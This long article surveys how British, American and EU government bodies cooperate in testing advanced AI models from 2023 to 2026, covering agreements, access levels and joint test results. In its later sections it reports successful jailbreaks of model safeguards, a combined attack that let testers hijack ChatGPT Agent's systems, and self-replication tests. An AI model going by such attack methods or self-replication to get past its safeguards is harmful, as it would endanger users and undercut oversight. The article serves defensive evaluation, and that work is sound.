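# Cooperation between national AI safety institutes and regulators on testing AI models

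## The institutes, the regulator and what they can share

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence models and study their potential dangers. The United Kingdom founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The United States announced its own the same month, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The European Union chose a regulator, the AI Office, which the European Commission created in January 2024. The office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task.

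These bodies study largely the same models, because a small number of companies, most of them American, build the most capable ones. Governments therefore have a reason to test together, agree on common methods and share their findings. What they can share depends a good deal on each body's legal position and on who owns the material.

### What testers measure

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give to an AI model to measure what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation that testers run before the developer releases the model, when the developer can still strengthen a safeguard or hold the release back.

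Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as find a flaw in software or guide someone through a chemical synthesis. On dangerous subjects, testers often want to know the "uplift", which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes as the help a person gets beyond what they already know.

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of putting a request that get past these defences. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the effort experts needed to jailbreak them for some kinds of malicious request. The institute's testers still found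 vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

One set of questions can test both a model's capability and its safeguards. DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the US institute, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reported that Scale ran roughly 30 models on it. On capability, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. On safeguards, the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

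AI agents, which plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser, are harder to test. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look correct even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way, so the tester has to read the whole sequence of steps. Some agent tests check for abilities that a model would need to escape human control. Success rates on the UK institute's tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

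Agent scores also depend on how much computing power the tester pays for. The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes the measured capability and how fast the leading models seem to improve. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Two governments could therefore run the same tasks on the same model and get different scores only because one had a larger budget.

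### Two institutes and a regulator

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and only new legislation could give it one. It therefore depends on developers' goodwill. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. According to DSIT's annual report (2026), it has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. In October, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

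The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was recently renamed, and its new name is the title of its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The institute too works through voluntary agreements with developers. Its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess adversary countries' systems. When it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This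 doesn't show that the US institute has tested more than the British one, because the US institute counts evaluations while the British institute counts models.

The centre is less secure than its workload suggests. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it had no permanent director. Two former officials told the AP that the government had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. In June, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

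The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The whole office has about 145 staff, according to a Commission official cited in the Swedish newspaper article *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS). That article estimates that only roughly 35 of them supervise the most capable models, while Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36 and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37. The office had carried out no technical evaluations by March 2025, when *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the UK institute.

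| | UK institute | US institute | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | Announced November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Parent body | DSIT | NIST | European Commission |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal power to demand it |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | – | About 145, of whom roughly 35 to 37 work on the most capable models |
| Money | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year (Associated Press) | – |
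| Tests | More than 30 models (July 2026) | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) | None by March 2025 |

The body with the strongest powers has perhaps a third as many specialists as the UK institute, which has no powers of compulsion. Each has something the other lacks, but that alone does not make an exchange possible.

### How much of a model a tester sees

Access to a model can vary widely in depth, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels.

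With black-box access, testers send queries and read the answers, much as a paying customer can, but they may also get special versions of the model. A developer may switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse requests. Testers need these versions because when a model refuses to explain a synthesis, they cannot tell whether it is able to. NIST notes that developers frequently give the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. To test the safeguards themselves, testers need them left on.

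Grey-box access exposes some of a model's internal workings. Testers may train the model further on their own data, or see the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text. With these probabilities, they can estimate the risk of a rare dangerous answer without having to see one first. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who relies on a sample of 1,000 answers will see no dangerous one about nine times out of ten.

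White-box access also shows testers the model's full internal state while it processes a request, and lets them alter that state or retrain the model towards a goal they choose. Charnock and colleagues argue that this yields the most accurate evaluations, because such methods can uncover dangerous capabilities that questions and answers miss. White-box access also carries the greatest risk of theft. Even the probabilities from grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design, and an attacker with deeper access might reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving testers a controlled interface, or by inviting testers to their premises.

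Time also limits what testers can do. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers can rarely design a new test or repeat a failed one in three weeks or less, so they run the tests they already have. A ready-made test from a partner is therefore most useful when time is short.

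### Access, tools, methods and results

Four things can pass between two governments' testers, and they differ in who owns them.

Developers control access to their models. An institute that has access under a voluntary agreement can hardly share it with a foreign colleague, who needs the developer's consent or a legal power. Developers have commercial reasons to refuse, since each additional tester could leak trade secrets. Sharing a model without safeguards is also a security risk. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. The American agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, where foreign officials would presumably need clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore suggest that the UK institute and the AI Office run joint tests on models already on the market, and keep any work that needs sensitive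 information or special access separate.

An institute can usually give away its testing tools, the software that runs a test and records the outcome. The UK institute has done so with Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, some of them in the United States. Test questions are harder to share. If they circulate widely, they may end up in developers' training data, and a model can then score well just because it has seen them before. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave FedScoop this reason for keeping the DualChem data private. Each partner who receives a private question set also makes a leak slightly more likely, and detailed questions about pathogens or weapons may themselves be dangerous.

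Methods include how many attempts to allow, how to grade an answer, and how to adjust prompts and tools so that a test shows what a model can really do (testers call this capability elicitation). Nobody owns most of this knowledge, and institutes publish a lot of it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces the US institute's draft guide to measuring uplift, which was released in November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Methods that work as attacks are the exception, because a technique for getting past a classifier is as useful to a criminal as it is to another tester.

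Results are harder to share because their ownership is mixed. The institute produces the findings, but from a product and often from documents that the developer supplied in confidence. What can be shared depends largely on the level of detail. An overall score reveals little, while a full transcript may contain information about specific pathogens or an unrepaired flaw in a safeguard. But other experts need the transcript to check whether the test was any good. As a compromise, testers can black out hazardous passages or sign non-disclosure agreements, and a developer can give a yes-or-no statement. Charnock and colleagues cite one that OpenAI gave to METR, an independent evaluator, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

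Some findings reach foreign partners. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that the institute's results feed into its daily work with international counterparts, but doesn't specify which results or how much detail. The US institute still publishes its methods, but it has stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, the Associated Press reported.

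Technology may ease some of these constraints. In March 2026 the US institute began work with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). One candidate is the secure enclave, protected hardware that can run one party's test on another party's model without either party seeing the other's material. Such tools are still slow on very large models and cumbersome to operate.

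### "High-risk" and "systemic risk" in EU law

People who work on AI policy often use "high-risk" loosely to describe a model that is among the most capable and could do great harm if it failed or were misused. The EU AI Act has no "high-risk" category for models, but it has two other categories that are easy to confuse.

Article 6 of the Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" according to their use. The term covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products or is itself such a product, and AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Even a simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be legally high-risk.

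The label "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" depends on a model's capabilities and reach, not on what its users do with it. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models itself. According to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, the systemic risks on the Commission's list include cyberattacks, the loss of human control over a model, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, the harmful manipulation of people, and dangers to their fundamental rights. This category comes closest to the loose meaning of "high-risk model". It overlaps with the US institute's mandate on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but not on fundamental rights.

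The distinction also determines who supervises what. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees the providers of general-purpose models and some systems that those providers build on their own models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. An institute in London or Washington that wants to compare findings on a leading model therefore has one main counterpart in the EU, the AI Office.

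### Reasons to cooperate, and reasons not to

The practical case for cooperation is mostly that good tests are expensive and few people can design them. The AI Office recruits slowly, largely because EU pay scales cannot match private AI salaries, and according to Dagens PS it will probably need more than 150 staff to supervise the most capable models. If two governments build the same test separately, they duplicate the work. Developers also have to make secure arrangements and set aside staff time for each outside tester. A company dealing with several governments in the weeks before a release might well prefer one common procedure, or mutual recognition, under which one authority accepts another's results instead of repeating the test.

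Some duplication is useful. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that two bodies sometimes choose to interpret the same evaluation separately, because a second interpretation is informative when the methods are uncertain.

The stronger objections are political. A developer that voluntarily shows a model to the UK institute may be less forthcoming if it expects the findings to reach a regulator that can fine it. Under its NIST mandate, the US institute must protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes cooperation with the AI Office awkward. Even close allies may want to examine models before their partners do. Press reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that British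 access stopped for 17 days.

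## The first agreements between governments, 2023 to 2024

Governments first set out how they might test AI models together at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Over the following year they turned that plan into agreements between pairs of governments and then into a network of ten members.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

On the second day of the summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of their conclusions, covers tests before and after a model's release. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that someone outside the company evaluates a model for dangers to national security, public safety and society. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving such judgements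 solely to the companies.

Under the statement, each government would see to the external evaluation of its own developers' models and share the outcomes with other countries where the models were going to be available, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Because most leading developers are American, a strict reading would have put the US government in charge of most tests and left other governments dependent on the results it shared. But the participants also preserved the right of other governments to protect their own citizens, and the UK was already seeking direct access to American models.

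Developers promised less at Bletchley than some press reports suggested. The Independent later described a voluntary scheme under which AI safety institutes could test new models before release. The chair's statement says the companies recognised the importance of working with governments on testing, but it doesn't specify any model, date or level of access. Earlier in 2023, the companies had made a more specific promise to give the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the British government, priority access to their models.

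The UK turned this taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on the day of the testing session. In the UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that they would seek the same access for the new body. They also wrote that it would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. One of its three core functions was to exchange information voluntarily with policymakers, companies and international partners. By early 2024 it had taken on 23 technical researchers and begun pre-deployment tests.

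The US announced its own institute the same week. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) tasked it with developing testing standards and coordinating with similar bodies in allied countries, starting with the British institute. In a statement published with the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". The UK also announced a partnership with Singapore, whose government wanted to build tools for evaluating advanced models.

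### The UK–US memorandum of April 2024

Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of how two governments intend to cooperate, and it normally has no legal force. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum's main elements.

The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. Two weeks after the signing, Donelan told Parliament that they were already aligning their scientific approaches and developing sets of evaluations for models and agents (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

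They also planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. This is the only commitment in the summary with a number, which makes it the easiest to check. The institutes didn't need a developer's permission to test a public model, but the exercise could not be a pre-deployment test. Legal IT Insider's *US and UK sign bilateral agreement to develop safety tests for AI models* relayed a Financial Times report that the partners would also evaluate private models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, but the official summary doesn't mention this. The institutes had met their commitment to a joint exercise by November 2024, when they and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the Network's pilot exercise.

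The institutes intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws, regulations and contracts. The reference to contracts leaves each institute bound by its agreements with developers. If a developer gives the UK institute access on condition that it doesn't share the findings abroad, the memorandum doesn't override that condition.

Under the memorandum, the two sides would carry out joint technical research and work with other governments on international standards for safety testing. They agreed only to "explore" exchanges of staff, which went no further than the plan to explore secondments that governments had made at Bletchley five months earlier.

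The summary contains no deadlines, budget or procedure for settling disagreements. Neither institute gains a right to test a model that the other can access. The summary also has no rules for handling classified or commercially secret material, apart from the general reference to laws and contracts. The loose terms did have the advantage of speed. The partnership took effect immediately, as ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported, although the US institute was only months old.

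According to The Digital Insider's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests*, the two governments modelled the partnership on the cooperation between GCHQ and the National Security Agency, the British and American agencies that intercept communications. The article gives no source for this, and the official summary does not make the comparison. Both partnerships join specialist technical bodies in the same two countries, but the comparison fits what the governments hoped for better than what they signed. GCHQ and the NSA gather intelligence themselves, so their governments can decide what to exchange, and have done so under a standing agreement since the 1940s. The AI institutes study products that belong to companies, which can refuse access or attach conditions to it. In April 2024 the institutes also had no long record of handling each other's secrets.

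### Canada, Seoul and the European Union

The UK announced its next agreement, with Canada, on 20 May 2024, when Canada was still working out the details of its planned institute. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two governments promised to create ways of sharing expertise on testing and to arrange secondments. This is a firmer commitment than "explore", the word used in the agreement with the United States.

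The UK–Canada partnership also covered computing power, which the published UK–US summary doesn't mention. The UK institute had priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of British supercomputers, and would share its allocation with the Canadian institute for joint research. This was practical help for the Canadian institute, which was starting from nothing, and it didn't require any developer's consent. The text doesn't provide for access to unreleased models or for the exchange of test results. The two governments planned to work towards a fuller memorandum, and they have since renewed the partnership.

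A day later, leaders of the same ten countries that had taken part in the Bletchley testing session, together with the EU, endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as:

- sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
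- exchanging evaluations and data sets, or creating them together
- setting up shared technical resources.

The leaders qualified several of these with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They described an international network as a "shared ambition", although according to the announcement carried by UKTIN they had committed to launching one. The Seoul statement went further than Bletchley on tools by raising the possibility of building evaluations jointly. It was vaguer on results, whereas the governments at Bletchley had specified that test outcomes should go to the countries where the model would be used.

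The European Union's AI Office and the US institute committed to a dialogue at a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council in Leuven on 4 and 5 April 2024. The dialogue was meant for exchanging scientific information on subjects such as benchmarks, potential risks and future trends, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). Science|Business reported that the two bodies would work together on tools for evaluating models. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) quotes Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, as expecting the dialogue to lead to something "much more tangible".

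The first session, in Washington on 11 July, had little to do with testing dangerous capabilities. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists three main topics: watermarking and other ways of authenticating AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for the benefit of society, with a focus on weather modelling. Experts from the US weather agency and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts took part. The two sides agreed to explore tools for tracing the origin of content, but announced no joint test of a model. These subjects were useful and probably easy, because they did not involve developers' secrets or the AI Office's future role as a regulator of American companies.

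### The founding of the Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not endorsed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had, but they took part in the network only through the EU. China, where some developers' models are close to the most advanced, was not a member. The US institute became the first chair.

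In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities:

- **Research:** advancing the study of risks and capabilities with outside scientists, and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** working towards common best practices, possibly through joint exercises and by sharing results from members' own evaluations.
- **Guidance:** developing shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
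- **Inclusion:** sharing information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

The testing priority comes closest to an exchange of findings, but the members qualified it too with "as appropriate". They created no duty to report dangerous results to one another and did not define which results would be appropriate to share.

The meeting covered AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment, but only the first track received funding. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024) announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated images, text and other content. The commitments came from the United States, Australia, South Korea and private funders, and the total appears to include only the first of four annual Korean payments of $1.8 million. The governments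 announced no comparable fund for joint evaluations, so each institute would have to supply its own staff and computing power.

The European Commission described "complementary testing" as a longer-term aim of the testing track. This would presumably let members divide the work, but they would have to trust one another's methods. The pilot exercise gave a first indication of how hard that might be, since small differences in method could affect the results.

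The AI Office and the UK coordinated the third track's main product, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). In it the members agreed that a risk assessment should have six qualities:

| Quality | What the members meant by it |
|---|---|
| Actionable | It can directly inform safety measures, for example by comparing a risk with a tolerance level set in advance |
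| Transparent | Its methods and results are as open as safety, privacy and commercial interests allow |
| Comprehensive | It uses several methods and connects a model's capabilities to harm in the real world |
| Multistakeholder | It draws on different disciplines and on people whom the risk may affect |
| Iterative | Assessors repeat it regularly, before and after release |
| Reproducible | Outside evaluators can repeat and check it, as far as possible |

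The criteria are sensible, but two governments could meet all six and still reach opposite conclusions about a model. The statement sets no common tolerance level and lists no tests, and each member remained free to conduct and adapt its own assessments. Reproducibility also conflicts somewhat with secrecy, because the questions and transcripts an outside evaluator would need are often too sensitive to release. The members acknowledged that openness would vary with the sensitivity of the material, but they did not work out who could see what.

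On the day the meeting opened, the US government also announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce for its most sensitive tests. The US institute led the taskforce, which included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and other American agencies. It would coordinate research and tests in areas such as nuclear, biological and cyber security. Its public description includes no role for foreign institutes. From the start, the United States therefore had a domestic forum for national security that was separate from the international forum for common methods.

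### What researchers expected, and what happened

Policy researchers writing about the institutes in 2024 generally favoured the Network but doubted that its members could share everything. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared the new bodies and grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *AI Safety Institutes characteristics, functions and challenges to date globally*, these were technical government institutions with a clear mandate on advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The AI Office differed because it would enforce a law, and that difference has grown since the office's powers took effect in August 2026.

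Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which Microsoft funded. The paper recommended that the members pick a few achievable projects and then work towards common testing methods. It warned that they might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. This was good advice, and the Network broadly followed it. The members ran joint exercises on methods in 2024 and 2025 and published common testing guidance in 2026.

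CSIS was also right that the members were unequally prepared. It noted that Australia and Kenya had not clearly said whether they would create institutes. Eighteen months later, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the Australian institute as "currently being established".

CSIS's hopes for American leadership were less well founded. It argued that the United States should earn its leadership of the Network by committing time and resources, and pointed to a budget request for $47.7 million more for the US institute and related AI work. Yet the institute now receives $10 million a year, only the level that CSIS had found typical of members in 2024. CSIS had noticed that the international summits were turning from safety towards adoption and innovation, but thought this might make them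 a better venue for the institutes. The shift went beyond the summits, and in 2025 the British and American institutes and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names.

In another IAPS analysis, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) saw little risk in members sharing testing software, lessons about how to set up an institute, or views on which models to test and for what. They expected more reluctance to share a model's architecture or techniques for eliciting its capabilities, because a rival could use these to build more powerful systems.

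Adan and colleagues saw a strong case for sharing some results, because it would reduce duplication and inform institutes that had no access of their own. But they warned that companies might be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they knew the findings would be shared, and that governments might hold back results that touched on national security. They suggested secure protocols for exchanging technical details, like those used by financial intelligence units.

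Adan and colleagues' worry about companies is hard to test. Developers have continued to sign agreements, but the UK institute doesn't disclose which results it passes to foreign counterparts, so outsiders can't tell how much sharing the companies have accepted. There is more evidence for the worry about governments, which may even have been too mild. Adan and colleagues suggested that institutes in countries with existing intelligence-sharing relationships might be the best partners for work on national security risks. The UK and the United States have one of the closest such relationships in the world, yet British access to new American models stopped for a time in September 2026, reportedly at the White House's request.

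## Joint British and American tests of developers' models, 2024 to 2026

In their April 2024 memorandum, the British and American institutes planned only a joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. By the end of that year they had also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They worked on both companies' safeguards in 2025, and in 2026 they joined other evaluators in a paper on how to check whether a test measured what its designers intended.

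### How two governments test one model

Each institute needed its own agreement with the developer. When the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, NIST announced that it would collaborate closely with the UK institute in giving the two companies feedback on safety improvements. Before the two institutes first tested a model together, the UK institute had already tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ahead of its release in June 2024, and shared the results with the US institute. Anthropic disclosed this in a model card quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

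In the joint tests, the institutes mostly covered the same subjects with different tasks. The US institute adapted public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that anyone can run. The UK institute also used some public tasks but relied more on its own private ones. Each institute ran its tests independently, but their staff worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (MLex, 2024) described "separate but complementary tests".

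The UK and US institutes both tested models as agents that work in a simple loop. The model reads the task and a record of its steps so far, proposes an action, and receives the result before proposing the next one. The US institute also ran several of its benchmarks in Inspect, the UK institute's testing software.

During the access period, staff first ran trials on a development set, practice tasks separate from the real test. They read the results by hand to look for faults that might have held the model back, and adjusted the prompts and tools. Then they ran the full test and corrected the remaining bugs. The developer received initial findings before release, and the public received a report afterwards.

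The UK institute left its biology findings out of both reports. American testers may well have seen them, since the two institutes' staff interpreted findings together. The companies published little about the tests. Anthropic mentioned the joint test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), released with the model, acknowledges the institutes' tests but leaves out the results.

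### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Four weeks later, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their findings on its safeguards and its skills in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes reported on it the same month but did not test its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They describe the time they had with each model only as "a limited period".

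For comparison, the institutes ran the original Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview on many of the same tasks. In the o1 test, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison. Developers have since replaced all these models with far more capable ones, so the scores don't describe current models. They are still useful as a record of what two governments' testers could find out in a few weeks at most, and of how much the results depended on their methods.

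| Subject and institute | What the score measures | Upgraded Sonnet (best comparison model) | o1 (best comparison model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, UK | "Technical non-expert" tasks solved in at least one of ten attempts | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Cyber, UK | "Cybersecurity apprentice" tasks solved in at least one of ten attempts | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
| Cyber, US | Cybench tasks solved in at least one of ten attempts | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
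| AI development, US | Improvement to an AI model, where 100% equals the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering, UK | Success rate | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Machine learning, UK | Success rate | 5% (0%) | 2% (2%) |
| General reasoning, UK | Success rate | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The UK institute had 47 of them, 32 private and 15 from a public competition. Experts rated their difficulty at levels that included "technical non-expert", meaning someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", meaning someone with one to three years of professional experience. After the automated runs, British testers gave the upgraded Sonnet hints on some tasks it had failed. On one of them, it regularly found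 two of the three weaknesses in the system but could not carry out the core of the attack, even with help. This showed how much a human partner would still have had to contribute, which a score of zero would not have shown.

The US institute tested o1 on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, and allowed it 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved every task that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them solved. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the runs and advised on how realistic the tasks were.

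The o1 report gives o1's score on apprentice tasks as 46% in the institutes' summary but 36% in the detailed results, without explaining the difference. It also gives the upgraded Sonnet a score of 46% on these tasks, while Sonnet's own report gives 36%. There were only 13 or 14 tasks at this level, so ten percentage points amount to one or two tasks.

To test skill at AI development, the US institute gave the models nine machine-learning problems, such as training a program to identify sea creatures in photographs. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% in the first report. In the second, it was one of the comparison models, none of which scored above 49% on the same problems, so its score fell by at least eight points. Between the two tests, the institute had doubled the number of attempts and changed the limits on messages and running time. Chance may also explain part of the drop, since the first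 score had a standard error of about seven points. Comparisons between two institutes with different budgets and agents are even less reliable than this one within a single institute.

The US institute tested the models' biology skills with 1,166 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Without extra tools, both models did worse than human experts on every question set except one about reading tables. With programming tools, the upgraded Sonnet slightly beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and o1 nearly matched them. When the institute removed the answer options from 200 of the sequence questions, o1 and most of the other models generally scored lower, which suggests they had got some of the original questions right by eliminating wrong answers. The institute remained uncertain how o1's biological skills would translate into real-world risk.

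The safeguards results for the upgraded Sonnet were the most worrying. Using publicly known jailbreaks, the US institute got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tried. The UK institute reused an attack it had developed for the original Sonnet, unchanged, and got the new model to comply with 78% of the requests from a public test set on the first try and 98% within five tries. Another language model graded the replies, and staff who checked samples by hand agreed with its grades more than 90% of the time. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions. Both institutes said this matched earlier research on other public models. They declined to say which requests a model ought to refuse, because companies and countries draw that line differently.

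Most of the limitations the institutes listed would make a model look weaker than it was. They spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they tried few agent designs. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes had to adapt their agents and run the full test again. That version also lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release. In the Sonnet test, the UK institute found that it had not run some software tasks the intended number of times and might have counted some technical breakdowns as model failures. Very few of its cyber tasks were hard enough to challenge an expert.

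### The safeguard work of 2025

On 12 September 2025 both companies described longer and closer cooperation with the institutes. The US institute had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and how the British institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse.

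The US institute had early access to ChatGPT Agent and tested it further after its release in July. Its team found two new security flaws. At first they thought an attacker could not exploit the flaws, but they then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

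The UK institute began testing in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models and internal policy documents. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse, and switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. The teams met roughly once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI repaired parts of the product, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers.

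According to OpenAI, the UK institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user who set off so many warnings would probably be banned.

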